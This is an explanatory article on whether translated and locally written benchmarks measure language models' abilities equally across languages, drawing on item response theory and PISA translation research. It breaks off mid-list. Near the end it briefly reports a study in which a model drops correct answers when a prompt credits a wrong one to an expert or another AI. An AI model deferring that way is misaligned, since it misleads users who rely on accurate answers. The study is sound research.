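# Comparing language models across languages: whether parallel question sets measure equal capability, and what performance gaps reveal

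## What a score in another language can and cannot show

Researchers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. To compare languages, they usually give a model the same questions in translation. A lower score in one language shows lower ability in that language only if the versions are equally hard, equally well translated and scored the same way.

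In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but 80.0% in French, its worst language. It solved 95.2% in Swahili, a low-resource language (one with little digital text available for training). Eight of the eleven models did worse in French than in Swahili.

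Four things could produce a difference of this kind, alone or together:

- The model. GPT-5 may understand French less well than English, or reason less well from a French text. It may also have met the English problems in training, and Peter and colleagues mention that memorised answers could widen the gap.
- The translation. If the French version states a different problem, through a wrong number or an ambiguous phrase, a model can solve what it reads and still get no mark.
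- The scoring. A short program picks the final number out of each reply and compares it with the expected answer. It counts a correct reply as wrong if the reply comes in a form that the program does not handle.
- Chance. The researchers put each problem to each model only once, and 250 problems are a small sample.

Chance is the easiest of these four explanations to assess. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a typical random error of about 2.7 percentage points in their difference, which could explain a gap of a few problems but hardly one of 44. The other three explanations are harder to tell apart using only the scores. All eleven models scored lower in French than in English, which would happen if the French test were faulty or if all the developers had trained on too little French mathematics. Still, this consistency was odd enough that Peter and colleagues went back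 and examined the test.

### Items and question sets

An item is one test question together with its answer key. A parallel question set contains the same items in two or more languages. Authors write the items in a source language, usually English, and translators translate them into the target languages. In a locally written question set, authors write items from scratch in each language, usually about things familiar to people where the language is spoken. The cross-lingual gap is the difference between a model's scores in two languages. It means little unless the languages and items are specified, as in "17.6 points between English and French on these 250 problems".

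Those problems make up MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a parallel set. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the set, which consists of 250 English word problems from an older collection, GSM8K, and their translations into ten languages. Professional translators did the work, and another translator checked a random sample of it. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and the answer is a number. In 2022 the best model solved an average of 55% of the problems across languages. By late 2025 strong models averaged above 90%, so a few faulty problems could account for much of any remaining gap.

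MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an English benchmark of nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) released *Global MMLU*, a version in 42 languages, including English, that combines professional, crowdsourced and machine translation. They also recruited people to review a sample of 2,850 English questions and found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge.

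*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reading test of 900 four-option questions about short passages. Human translators produced the test in 122 language variants (some languages appear in two scripts). Each passage contains everything needed to answer the questions about it.

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 locally written questions in 44 languages from 1,926 examinations, including school exams, professional licensing tests and driving tests. Collecting questions this way does not ensure that the Greek ones are as hard as the Persian ones, so a model may score lower in one language only because its examinations were more advanced.

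Parallel question sets are meant to keep difficulty equal across languages, and their makers often write as if translation had achieved this. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that Belebele "poses an equivalent challenge in all languages". *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which puts 11,829 harder multiple-choice questions into 29 languages, likewise describes identical questions as a way of controlling for difficulty. Both groups took care over their translations. For MMLU-ProX, pairs of professional translators rated samples in 15 languages for accuracy, fluency and completeness. But these ratings don't measure difficulty. An accurate, fluent translation can still be harder to work with than the original, for instance because the target language has only a rare word for a common English one.

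### Ability and difficulty in one formula

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, from the record of right and wrong answers. The simplest member is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, the unit for the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one logit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two logits above.

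Take GPT-5's two scores and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that all 250 problems are equally hard. A success rate of 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1, which puts ability 3.7 logits above difficulty. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or 1.4 logits. Between English and French the distance has therefore shrunk by 2.3 logits. The formula yields the same 80% if GPT-5's ability is 2.3 logits lower in French, if the French problems are 2.3 logits harder, or if the two changes add up to 2.3 in any other proportion. (Logits also show how percentages mislead near the top of the scale. A loss of one logit takes a model from 97.6% to 93.7%, but from 50% to 27%.)

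Inferring a difference in ability from scores in two languages requires an assumption about difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in stating its assumption, which is that an item has the same intrinsic difficulty in every language version. Its Rasch model therefore has one difficulty for each item and a separate ability for each language. When a language model's log-odds of answering an item correctly are compared across two languages, the difficulty cancels and only the difference in ability remains. Any difficulty added by translation therefore appears in the results as lower ability. Zhang and colleagues translated the questions about local culture into English and kept only items whose translations native speakers rated highly, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not test it.

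When the assumption fails for an item, the item is harder in one language than in the other for test-takers of equal ability. Psychometricians (specialists in educational and psychological measurement) call this differential item functioning, or DIF. If a model solves fewer problems in French generally, its failure on one French problem is not a sign of DIF unless that problem is harder for it than its general level in French would suggest. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found many items with DIF in MGSM and Global-MMLU.

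"Equal ability" is hard to apply when the same model takes both versions of a test, because its ability in French may differ from its ability in English, and the test is supposed to measure that difference. The answers alone cannot show whether translation made every item harder by the same amount, because no single item would stand out and the pattern of answers would match that of a less able model. A researcher has to assume that certain items, called anchor items, kept their difficulty, or find evidence outside the models' answers, for example from people who took the same test.

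### Three claims that need different evidence

People use scores in two languages to conclude that a model ranks the same among models in both, that it is equally capable in both, or that it serves speakers of both equally well. They often treat these claims as interchangeable, though evidence for one may not support another.

A ranking of models can hold even when one language version of a test is considerably harder than another. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, explain that when a psychological test is given in different cultures, an item may be harder for everyone in one group and still separate stronger from weaker test-takers equally well in both groups. Comparing scores between the groups is then unfair, but the order within each group doesn't change. Likewise, if a French version is harder for all models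 by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. The ranking is at risk when how well items separate strong models from weak ones, called discrimination in IRT, is high in one language and low in the other.

The order of the models changed between languages in the MGSM results. GPT-5 tied for fifth place in English but came tenth of eleven in French, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 rose from joint eighth to second. The English places deserve little weight, since all eleven scores were within 4.4 points of one another. Still, GPT-5 scored 1.2 points above DeepSeek R1 in English and 10.8 points below it in French, so whatever lowered the French scores probably affected some models more than others. The choice of questions can also change the order. Singh and colleagues compared the rankings of 14 models with their order on a mixed sample of MMLU questions. They found an average of 3.4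 rank changes using only the culturally neutral questions and 5.7 using only the culturally sensitive ones.

Claiming equal ability requires the strongest equivalence between the two versions. In Fischer and Karl's scheme, the items must measure the same thing in both groups and discriminate equally well before one can compare patterns, such as which topics a group finds easier. Comparing average scores, and reading the difference as a difference in ability, also requires equal difficulty and an equal chance of guessing right.

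The general name for this requirement is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it formally as the condition that, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers does not depend on the group. They call it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They are criticizing the use of human tests on language models, but part of their argument also applies to comparisons across languages. Test-makers calibrate items on a particular population, and the same score may not mean the same thing outside it. Difficulty therefore depends on who takes the test, so a problem that French and English schoolchildren find equally hard need not be equally hard for a model in both languages.

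*Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on bias tests, points out that models split text into pieces called tokens, and that the same content produces very different numbers of tokens in different languages. As a result, scores based on the probability a model assigns to a text are not in the same units across languages.

Even if a comparison meets all these conditions, any remaining difference in ability may combine several effects. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can understand English better than the local language and yet access some local knowledge more easily through the local language. These two effects offset each other, and the raw gap shows only their sum.

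Matching test items cannot establish that a model serves speakers of different languages equally well, because that depends on what they use it for. MMLU has questions on US law and US accounting. Equal scores on those questions in Hindi and English show equal ability on them, but are little guide to how well the model would answer a Hindi speaker's question about Indian law. Romanou and colleagues built INCLUDE for this reason, since someone who asks a legal question in Greek is probably affected by Greek law. One can also judge usefulness within each language against a local standard, such as the pass mark of a licensing examination, without making the tests equally difficult. The percentages are then no longer directly comparable, and a model that scores 75% on Greek examinations and 65% on Persian ones may be doing equally well by the standards of both countries. Examinations are also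 only a proxy for what people ask a model in daily life.

### The order of the checks

Anyone making or judging a cross-lingual comparison can consider the possible explanations in a fairly natural order. The first step is to look at human testing, because examiners have tried for decades to make translated tests equally difficult for people, and their record shows how much one can expect. The next is to consider the choice between translated and locally written items, which depends on which of the three claims is at stake. If the items are translations, someone has to check them for errors and measure how much those errors change the scores. Then the instructions to the model and the program that reads its replies have to work the same way in every language.

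It makes sense to estimate whether each item kept its difficulty across languages only after checking the scoring, because a misread reply looks like a wrong answer, and an item whose correct French answers the program keeps rejecting looks like a hard item. Repeated runs then show whether the remaining gap is larger than the variation in a model's own answers. If a gap remains after these checks, it probably comes from the model, and the next question is whether the model fails to understand the language or lacks the knowledge. Explaining GPT-5's French score requires more than one of these checks.

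## How well difficulty can be matched for human test-takers

International school surveys have long tried to make one test equally hard in many languages. The best known is PISA (Programme for International Student Assessment), in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Governments judge their schools partly by the results, so the organisers have good reason to take translation seriously. Hundreds or thousands of people also take each version, which gives the organisers data that makers of language-model benchmarks usually lack.

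### How PISA makes its versions

Grisay, de Jong and colleagues (2007), in *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries*, describe the procedure for the 2006 round, in which 58 countries needed 77 versions in 42 languages. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The developers prepare every item in two source languages, English and French. They add notes on likely translation problems, and for reading items they state what the item should test.
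2. PISA recommends double translation. One translator works from the English text and another from the French.
3. The national team reconciles the two drafts into a single version. Where the drafts differ, the team can often see that one of them has followed a quirk of its source language. A committee of national experts helps with terminology and checks that the material suits the country's pupils.
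4. A verifier compares the result with the source texts. Verifiers are professional translators who know both source languages and have a native command of the target language. The national team enters the corrections or argues against them, and the verifier then looks over the test booklets, including the layout and graphics.
5. Pupils in every country take the items in a field trial. Analysts send each national team a list of "dodgy items" that behaved oddly there, and the team looks for an explanation. It can still correct an item at this stage. After the main survey it can only ask whether to leave the item out of the country's results.

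The field trial also reveals faults that no translator could fix. In 2006 the developers dropped 46 of 247 science items for severe flaws in both source texts and in many countries.

Since the 2015 round, PISA's analysts have been able to keep an item that misfits in one language group, meaning that pupils' answers there stray from what the item's international difficulty predicts. They can estimate the item's difficulty, and how well it separates strong pupils from weak ones, separately for that group, rather than deleting the item and losing the information in pupils' answers. The item still helps to measure pupils within the group, but it no longer helps to place the group on the common scale. Only the items that keep their international parameters, called anchor items, are used for that. If the anchor items are all slightly too hard in one language, this method does not correct the error.

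### How far the difficulties agree

If translation did not affect difficulty, each item would be equally hard in every version. In *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA reading assessments*, Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur checked how close two tests came to this: the PISA 2000 reading test and PIRLS 2001 (Progress in International Reading Literacy Study), which tests pupils of about nine or ten. They fitted a Rasch model to each national version separately, set the average difficulty of each version to zero, and compared every item's national difficulty with its international one.

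About 80% of the variation in difficulty between items was common to all versions. The average distance between an item's national and international difficulty was 0.33 logits in PISA and 0.39 in PIRLS. A shift of a third of a logit changes a 50% chance of a right answer to 58% or 42%. For a test-taker with a 97% chance, the same shift toward greater difficulty lowers it by only about one percentage point.

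Some of this scatter would exist without translation, because pupils in different countries have different lessons and read different things, and every estimate of difficulty has some sampling error. To see how much, Grisay and colleagues made the same calculation for Australia's eight states and territories, where everyone took the same English test. They also compared countries that share a language. The figures below are for PISA 2000.

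| Versions | Compared with | Average shift of an item, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Australian states and territories, same English text | Australia as a whole | 0.16 |
| Seven English versions, each adapted slightly from the source | The English group | 0.15 |
| Four German versions, adapted from a shared translation | The German group | 0.15 |
| Five Spanish versions, each translated independently | The Spanish group | 0.30 |
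| 39 versions in Indo-European languages | All versions | 0.32 |
| Eight versions in other languages, such as Japanese and Finnish | All versions | 0.43 |

So an item shifts about twice as much between countries in general as it does within one English-speaking country. The Spanish row is the most suggestive for anyone who translates benchmarks. Five teams translated the same test into the same language, and their versions differed from one another about twice as much as the German ones did. Spain, Mexico, Chile, Peru and Argentina also differ in more than their translations, and the PIRLS results point the other way. There, three countries that shared a Russian translation differed more than pairs of countries that had each made their own French, Greek or Spanish one. (Part of this reversal is arithmetic. In a group of two, each version lies only half their difference away from the group's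 average, which makes pairs look more alike than larger groups.)

In both surveys, difficulty matched less closely for versions in non-Indo-European languages and for versions in poorer countries. The two traits overlap, but each had an effect after Grisay and colleagues allowed for the other. The share of variation in difficulty that a PISA version had in common with the others ranged from 54% for the Indonesian version to 91% for the French version in Belgium.

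The common share also varies by subject. Grisay and colleagues (2007) put it at 91% for mathematics in 2003, 82% for reading in 2000 and 79% for science in 2006. This is mildly good news for mathematics benchmarks such as MGSM, since most of what makes a mathematics problem hard apparently survives translation. In the science trial, translations into other Western or European languages showed no more bias than the English and French versions taken straight from the source texts, which is also reassuring.

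The verifiers' reports did not predict well which versions would have unusual patterns of difficulty. The 2007 paper compares the number of serious errors that verifiers found in each version with the share of its difficulty pattern that was peculiar to it, after removing random error. The correlation was only 0.20, compared with 0.75 for whether the language was Indo-European. National teams had corrected most of the errors before pupils saw the items, so the count is at best a rough indication of the errors that remained. Still, the low correlation suggests that a version can pass a careful check by professional translators and still have its own pattern of difficulty.

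### What the scatter does to a total score

Shifts in the difficulty of single items partly cancel out in a total score, because some items become harder and others easier. If the shifts follow a bell curve, an average size of 0.33 logits corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.42. The difference between two versions of an item then has a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the shifts are independent, the averages of two 25-item versions typically differ by 0.6 divided by the square root of 25, which is 0.12 logits, or 3 percentage points for a test-taker near 50%. With 250 items, the difference falls to about 0.04 logits, or one point.

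GPT-5's English and French scores on the 250 problems of MGSM differed by 2.3 logits. Logits measured on pupils may not carry over to language models, and MGSM's translators did not follow PISA's procedure. Even so, the ordinary scatter found in school surveys is far too small to explain such a gap. Something would have to shift the difficulty of many items in the same direction, or make some of them nearly impossible to get right.

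The calculation assumes that shifts in the two directions balance out, and the reading study could not test that assumption. Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur set the average difficulty of every version to zero, which removed any shift common to a whole version before their analysis began. They had little choice, because no one can detect such a shift from pupils' answers alone.

The usual search for differential item functioning (DIF) can miss a text that is harder throughout, because it compares pupils with the same total score and the harder text lowers that score too. This problem is central to El Masri, Baird and Graesser's criticism of PISA's science test in *Language effects in international testing*.

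El Masri and colleagues give several reasons why all or much of a test version could be harder even after a faultless translation. Some languages need more words. According to a study they cite, the German version of PISA was 17% longer than the English one and the Finnish version 8% longer, though all pupils had the same two hours. Readers of Arabic have to read text from right to left but the time axis of a graph from left to right. Scientific terms may also be everyday words in one language and rare in another. In their own example item, about phases of the moon, English pupils may stumble over "waxing crescent", whereas the French name, *premier croissant*, uses familiar words and brings to mind the shape of a pastry. In Arabic the crescent is easy, but the word for a new moon is a technical term that pupils seldom meet outside a lesson on the subject.

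From this they conclude that language is part of what a science test measures and that comparing language versions is, strictly speaking, indefensible. Their point about the blind spot holds, but their evidence is too thin to support this conclusion. They analyse examples and do not estimate DIF, so a reader cannot tell whether the burdens they describe lower pupils' scores by ten points or a tenth of a point. The moon example also suggests that the burdens may partly cancel out, since each language has its own awkward words.

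Not all of these burdens would affect a language model. Without a time limit, a longer German version only adds tokens for the model to process. Rare words could affect it, particularly in a language with little training text, but which words are rare for a model depends on its training data, and a 12-year-old's vocabulary is a poor guide to that.

### Which items shift most

Shifts are more common when an item depends on a few exact words. In *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999) studied Hebrew verbal reasoning items from the Israeli university entrance test and their Russian translations. They used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares how often Hebrew and Russian speakers with the same total score answer each item correctly. They found DIF in 34% of all items and 65% of the analogies.

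An analogy item gives a pair of words and asks for another pair related in the same way. It has no surrounding text, so if one of the words has only a rare or ambiguous equivalent in Russian, the reader can't work out its meaning from context. A panel of translators who were shown the DIF suggested that it came from differences in word difficulty, item format, content and cultural relevance.

Drummond (2011), in *Predicting Differential Item Functioning in Cross-Lingual Testing*, found a similar ranking of item types on the national test that decides who receives university scholarships in Kyrgyzstan. Reading comprehension items translated better from Russian into Kyrgyz than analogies and sentence completions did. Sentence completions translated less well partly because a gap that works in a Russian sentence may not work with Kyrgyz word order.

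These percentages are hard to compare with PISA's third of a logit, because the share of items with DIF depends on the threshold and on the number of test-takers. Their ordering is more useful, and suggests that a benchmark of questions about passages, such as Belebele, is more likely to keep its difficulty across languages than one that tests vocabulary or wordplay. Questions about passages can still have DIF, though. In the reading study by Grisay and colleagues, when countries with a common language were compared, more than 80% of the DIF came from individual questions and the rest from the passages they belonged to. Replacing an awkward passage would therefore remove little of the DIF.

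### Whether reviewers can foresee the shifts

Trying items out on people is expensive, so it would help if bilingual reviewers could predict which ones translation had made easier or harder. They can do this for some errors. In a well-known example, an English question asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish translation said "swimming feet", which gives away the answer, the sea. Anyone who reads both versions will notice this and know that it helps the Swedish test-takers.

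Most shifts in difficulty are harder to see. In *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning*, Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999) studied a mathematics test and a social studies test for sixth-graders in a Canadian province. For each test, they compared the answers of 2,200 pupils who took it in English with those of 2,200 who took it in French. They counted an item as showing differential item functioning if at least two of three statistical methods flagged it. Seven of the 50 mathematics items and 26 of the 49 social studies items met this criterion.

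Two professional translators, who did not know these results, then independently translated the French tests back into English. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger compared the back-translations with the original and judged that the meaning had changed in two of the seven mathematics items and six of the 26 social studies items. They found no problem with the translation of the other 25.

One of the items with a visible difference was about the time between a morning and an afternoon hour. The English version used a 12-hour clock with AM and PM, and the French version used a 24-hour clock, which makes the interval easier to see and two of the four answer options plainly wrong. The French pupils did better on this item than their general level would suggest. French speakers often use the 24-hour clock, so a translator could easily have made this change without thinking of it as an error.

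The three reviewers looked at the statistics before settling their final ratings, so the study was not a pure forecast. Seeing the statistics should have helped them find differences, which makes the 25 unexplained items more striking. But the explanation may lie outside the text. The French group were immersion pupils, whose first language is not French and who attend French-language programmes in English-speaking schools. The French social studies test had 24% more words than the English one, and some items may have been hard because these children were reading in a second language. Gierl and colleagues also point out that the total score becomes a questionable basis for comparison when more than half the items show DIF, so some of the 26 may be false positives.

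Drummond set up a stricter trial. Ten bilingual teachers, translators and linguists answered 38 verbal items from the Kyrgyz test in both languages, without knowing how examinees had done on them. They rated how much the two versions of each item differed in content, meaning or difficulty, on a scale from identical to clearly different. They also described the difference and said which group it was likely to favour. In a group discussion, they agreed on how many high ratings should count as a joint prediction of DIF.

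Their predictions had a modest positive correlation with the measured DIF, but except for the sentence completions, they could not say consistently which language group a difference favoured. A reviewer who knows that an item has changed, but not which group the change favours, can recommend rewriting it but cannot say whether the existing scores are too high or too low.

This evidence is limited because the study covered only 38 items, and only a few showed differential item functioning (DIF) large enough to matter. More experienced reviewers might also do better. Kyrgyzstan had no professional psychometricians, none of the reviewers had taken part in a DIF study before, and Drummond left two reviewers out of his analysis because their forms were incomplete or muddled. Still, the reviewers were probably at least as well prepared as most people who check translations for language-model benchmarks,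 and they spent about ten hours on the items.

### Perceived and measured difficulty

Reviewers report perceived difficulty, which is their impression of how hard an item would be for somebody else. Measured difficulty comes from the answers of people who took the item. A reviewer could judge that a translation made an item harder when it actually made it easier, and an item from PISA 2006 about genetically modified crops shows how. In English the right option reads "To include various growth conditions for corn." The Arabic translator made it much longer and more formal, describing an aim to test the effect of different environmental conditions on the growth of corn, but left the wrong options simple. El Masri and colleagues first suppose that the dense wording makes the item harder, then consider that it may make it easier because pupils may be drawn to the only option that sounds scientific.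 They leave the question open, since only pupils' answers could settle it.

The translators' ratings of MMLU-ProX reflect their perceptions, but they are still useful because they make gross errors like the "swimming feet" less likely.

Reviewers are more useful after statistics have identified the items with DIF than before. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, a follow-up to the Israeli study, Allalouf reports that a panel of translators and researchers rewrote 37 such items, which new test-takers then answered. DIF fell in 27 items, significantly in 12, though some of this improvement may be due to chance, since items selected for large DIF tend to look less extreme when measured again. DIF rose in eight items, significantly in two, even though the panel knew the size, direction and probable cause of each item's original DIF.

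### PISA items as a test for language models

PISA's translations are among the best available, which makes them attractive for comparing languages. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, June 2026) reports results for 25 multiple-choice items that the OECD has released in official translations into 43 languages. Fourteen are reading items from 2018 and eleven are mathematics items from 2022, and none needs pictures. Sapenov and Savelka gave the items to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude models five times each, at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

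With high effort, GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7% across the 43 languages and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6%. GPT-5.1's scores ranged from 90.4% in Bulgarian, Greek and Spanish to 100% in German. Claude Opus 4.5's ranged from 88% in Greek to 100% in seven languages, including English, Georgian and Turkish. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1's average fell to 78.9%. The 87.5% average for Claude in that setting came from a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, because reasoning could not be switched off in Opus. The instructions also told Claude to write out its reasoning, while GPT-5.1 had to reply with a single letter. We can therefore learn something about the effect of reasoning from GPT-5.1's drop, but very little from Claude's.

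High averages in 43 languages are good evidence that these late-2025 models can read school-level texts and solve school-level problems in all of them. The differences between the languages are much harder to interpret, because the test has only 25 items and each is worth four percentage points. Repeating each item five times shows how consistently a model answers it but doesn't add items to the test. Claude's 88% in Greek means 15 wrong answers out of 125, which could come from failing the same three items every time.

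In effect it has fewer. PISA places nine of the items at its two highest levels of difficulty, and these account for about 94% of Claude's wrong answers and 83% of GPT-5.1's, over all settings. On the ten easiest items both model families scored above 99%, so those items can hardly show a difference between languages even where one exists. A few hard items can also produce odd results. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 76.8% in English and 84.8% in Dutch, Hungarian and Russian. It would be rash to infer that it reasons better in Hungarian than in English, since the whole difference amounts to two items. (How large a spread chance alone would produce across so many languages is a separate calculation.)

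Greek is a more interesting case, because it was the lowest-scoring or joint lowest-scoring language for both models at high effort. Both companies may have trained their models on too little Greek. Or the Greek wording of two or three hard items may be more difficult than the English, or contain an error that every verifier missed. The totals fit either explanation. Someone who reads Greek could check the items that both models failed, using the data that Sapenov and Savelka have released.

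Sapenov and Savelka also ran all the items in Google Translate versions. The models scored no worse on these than on the official texts. At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored 96.1% on the machine translations and 95.7% on the official texts, while Claude scored 97.4% and 96.6%. Results were similar at the other effort levels. They conclude that good machine translation may often be adequate for large multilingual tests of reasoning.

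For overall averages on items like these, that seems reasonable. But the comparison would miss many faults that matter. A strong model scoring near the ceiling can work out what a clumsy sentence must mean, and an average over 43 languages can hide poor machine translations in one of them. Equal scores also need not mean equal quality, because a machine translation may stay closer to the wording of the source. That could make it easier for a model trained on far more English than any other language, even if a native speaker finds it stilted. The official versions had also been on the public web, so the models may have been trained on both the items and the answers.

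PISA's difficulty levels do not solve the problem of comparing languages, because each item has a single international level, estimated from the answers of pupils in many countries. Sapenov and Savelka apply that level to all 43 versions, so an item labelled hard in English is also labelled hard in Kazakh, whether or not Kazakh pupils found it as hard relative to the other items. Given the scatter in earlier PISA rounds, the difficulty of many items in any one language probably differs from the international value by a few tenths of a logit. The paper does not report how often pupils answered these 25 items correctly, so its remark that the models perform about as well as 15-year-olds is only a rough impression.

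Pupils' answers could be used to estimate difficulty separately for each language, which would be an improvement, but the estimates would still measure difficulty for pupils rather than for models. One of the two researchers, who reads Kazakh and Russian, noticed that when Claude was given a question in Kazakh, it sometimes worked through it in Russian and sometimes in Kazakh, with identical settings. A Kazakh sentence that slows down a 15-year-old may be easy for a model that translates it into Russian first, but the model may also mistranslate a sentence that any pupil in Kazakhstan would understand.

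## Choosing between translated and locally written questions

In each PISA country, a committee checks that the material suits the pupils who will take the test. Translators of language-model benchmarks usually start from a finished English test, and some of its questions make little sense in other countries. One MMLU question, for example, asks which statement about voting behaviour in the United States is inaccurate.

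Writing new questions in each language avoids this problem, because Bengali questions can then be about Bengali topics, but nothing ensures that they are as difficult as the English ones.

### How much culture a translated test carries

To review MMLU's cultural content, Singh and colleagues had 200 professional and volunteer annotators examine 50 English questions from each of its 57 subjects. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label for cultural, regional or dialect knowledge counted if at least half of them chose it. The team classed the 792 questions with at least one such label as culturally sensitive and the other 2,058 as neutral.

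Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, and nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. Translating the test into Hindi or Yoruba keeps all of this content.

Global-MMLU includes the labels in all 42 languages, so anyone can score a model separately on sensitive and neutral questions. The two subsets also cover different subjects, so the difference between the scores doesn't reflect culture alone. Science, engineering and mathematics make up 45% of the neutral questions and 3% of the sensitive ones, while the humanities make up 10% and 56%. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, because the models scored lower in science and medicine than in the humanities and social sciences.

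They also made a smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, with 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions in each of 15 languages. Where possible, they took equal numbers of both kinds from each subject. On this version, the open-weight models they tested (models anyone can download) scored lower on the sensitive questions. The apparent effect of culture therefore reversed once the subjects were roughly balanced.

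Subject mix probably also explains part of why the 14 models, all from 2024, changed rank more on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones. In Chinese, 12 models changed rank, and the smaller of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba fell three places. In English, only four models moved, by one place each. The larger Qwen model lost a place in all ten high-resource languages. This may reflect the near absence of science and mathematics from the sensitive subset, since Qwen models tend to be relatively strong in both, rather than a weakness in cultural knowledge.

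The neutral ranking was also bound to look more stable because Singh and colleagues compared each subset's ranking with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, 72% of which are the neutral questions themselves. The sensitive subset is less than half the size of the neutral one, so chance affects its ranking more. The shifts were small even on the sensitive questions, adding up to 7.3 places per language, or about half a place per model.

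### When the topics differ as well as the languages

Official examinations avoid imported content because each country writes its own, but INCLUDE shows a drawback of using them. For their main test, Romanou and colleagues took up to 550 questions per language, most of them on subjects that may depend on the region. They removed surplus wrong answers so that every question had four options, making the chance of guessing correctly the same in every language. But they could not cover the same subjects in every language because they were limited to the examinations they could find.

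The table shows the results of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in four languages.

| Language | Examination questions | Overall score | Score in humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 500 in humanities | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Hebrew | 500 for licences such as driving, 50 in humanities | 86.2% | 62.0% |
| Korean | 250 in social science, 250 from professional examinations | 69.0% | 91.6% |
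| Basque | 500 from professional examinations | 64.8% | no questions |

GPT-4o's overall score was much lower in Korean than in Georgian or Hebrew, but in the humanities and social sciences it did best in Korean. Its overall Korean score was low because of the professional examinations, where it answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. If the Hebrew questions had come from professional examinations and the Korean ones from driving tests, it might well have scored higher in Korean than in Hebrew.

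Scores in the humanities and social sciences alone are not comparable across languages either, since the exam papers may differ in level. The Hebrew figure also comes from only 50 questions, so a random error of about seven points is normal. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that both subject and difficulty vary between languages. They also warn against attributing low scores only to a lack of regional knowledge, since mathematics and chemistry, which are much the same everywhere, were among GPT-4o's weakest subjects.

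The history examinations allowed a better-controlled comparison, because some languages had examinations on both the region's own history and general or world history. GPT-4o did better on general history in all of these languages except Telugu. Since language and subject stay the same, this is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o had less knowledge of regional history, although the two kinds of examination may have differed in difficulty. It provides little evidence of whether GPT-4o was more proficient in Greek than in Armenian.

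INCLUDE also contains questions from older collections, so Romanou and colleagues could compare scores on the old and newly collected questions within a language. Scores on the old questions generally predicted scores on the new ones across models in one language, but not across languages for one model. One would expect this if some collections are harder than others for every model.

The same caution applies to measures other than accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested how often models abandon a correct answer when the prompt attributes a wrong one to someone else, such as an expert or another AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.8% of cases in English and 24.0% in Tamil. The English and Tamil questions came from benchmarks that are not translations of each other and may differ in subject and difficulty, so Ravikiran and Vohra do not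 attribute the difference to language.

### Both kinds of question in 31 languages

To find out how much the choice of questions matters, researchers need to give the same models both kinds in the same languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, did this at the technology company Meta. They collected 500 local questions in each of 31 languages, including English, in five steps:

1. They took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language between 2016 and 2021 and sampled passages from them. Annotators rated each topic from 1, for something local and obscure such as a small radio station, to 5, for something known worldwide such as YouTube. The researchers dropped topics rated above 3.
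2. Native speakers wrote challenging questions about the passages, each with one short correct answer. They began with a pilot of 50 questions per language.
3. Reviewers from a different company checked the questions, made small corrections and sent back those with larger faults for replacement.
4. Two more people answered each question. The researchers discarded it if either of them considered the recorded answer wrong, or gave a different answer because the question was ambiguous.
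5. Human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English. Google Translate then produced a second version of every translation.

None of these steps matches difficulty across languages. Each team of writers decided for itself what counted as challenging, and the 6,000th most visited page in Khmer may be less familiar to Khmer readers than the 6,000th in English is to English readers. Models do seem to find questions from more visited pages easier. They averaged 24% on the public half of the questions, which came from the most visited pages, and 21% on the hidden half, which came from the others. All the results below come from the public half, which has 250 questions per language.

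Hupkes and Bogoychev use four measures:

- Exact match is the percentage of replies that agree word for word with an accepted answer, after some tidying of punctuation and capitals.
- The gap is the difference between a model's best and worst languages.
- The mother-tongue effect is the score on a language's local questions, asked in that language, minus the score on the same questions in English. A positive value means the model did better in the local language.
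- The locality effect is the score on a language's local questions minus the score on the English questions translated into that language.

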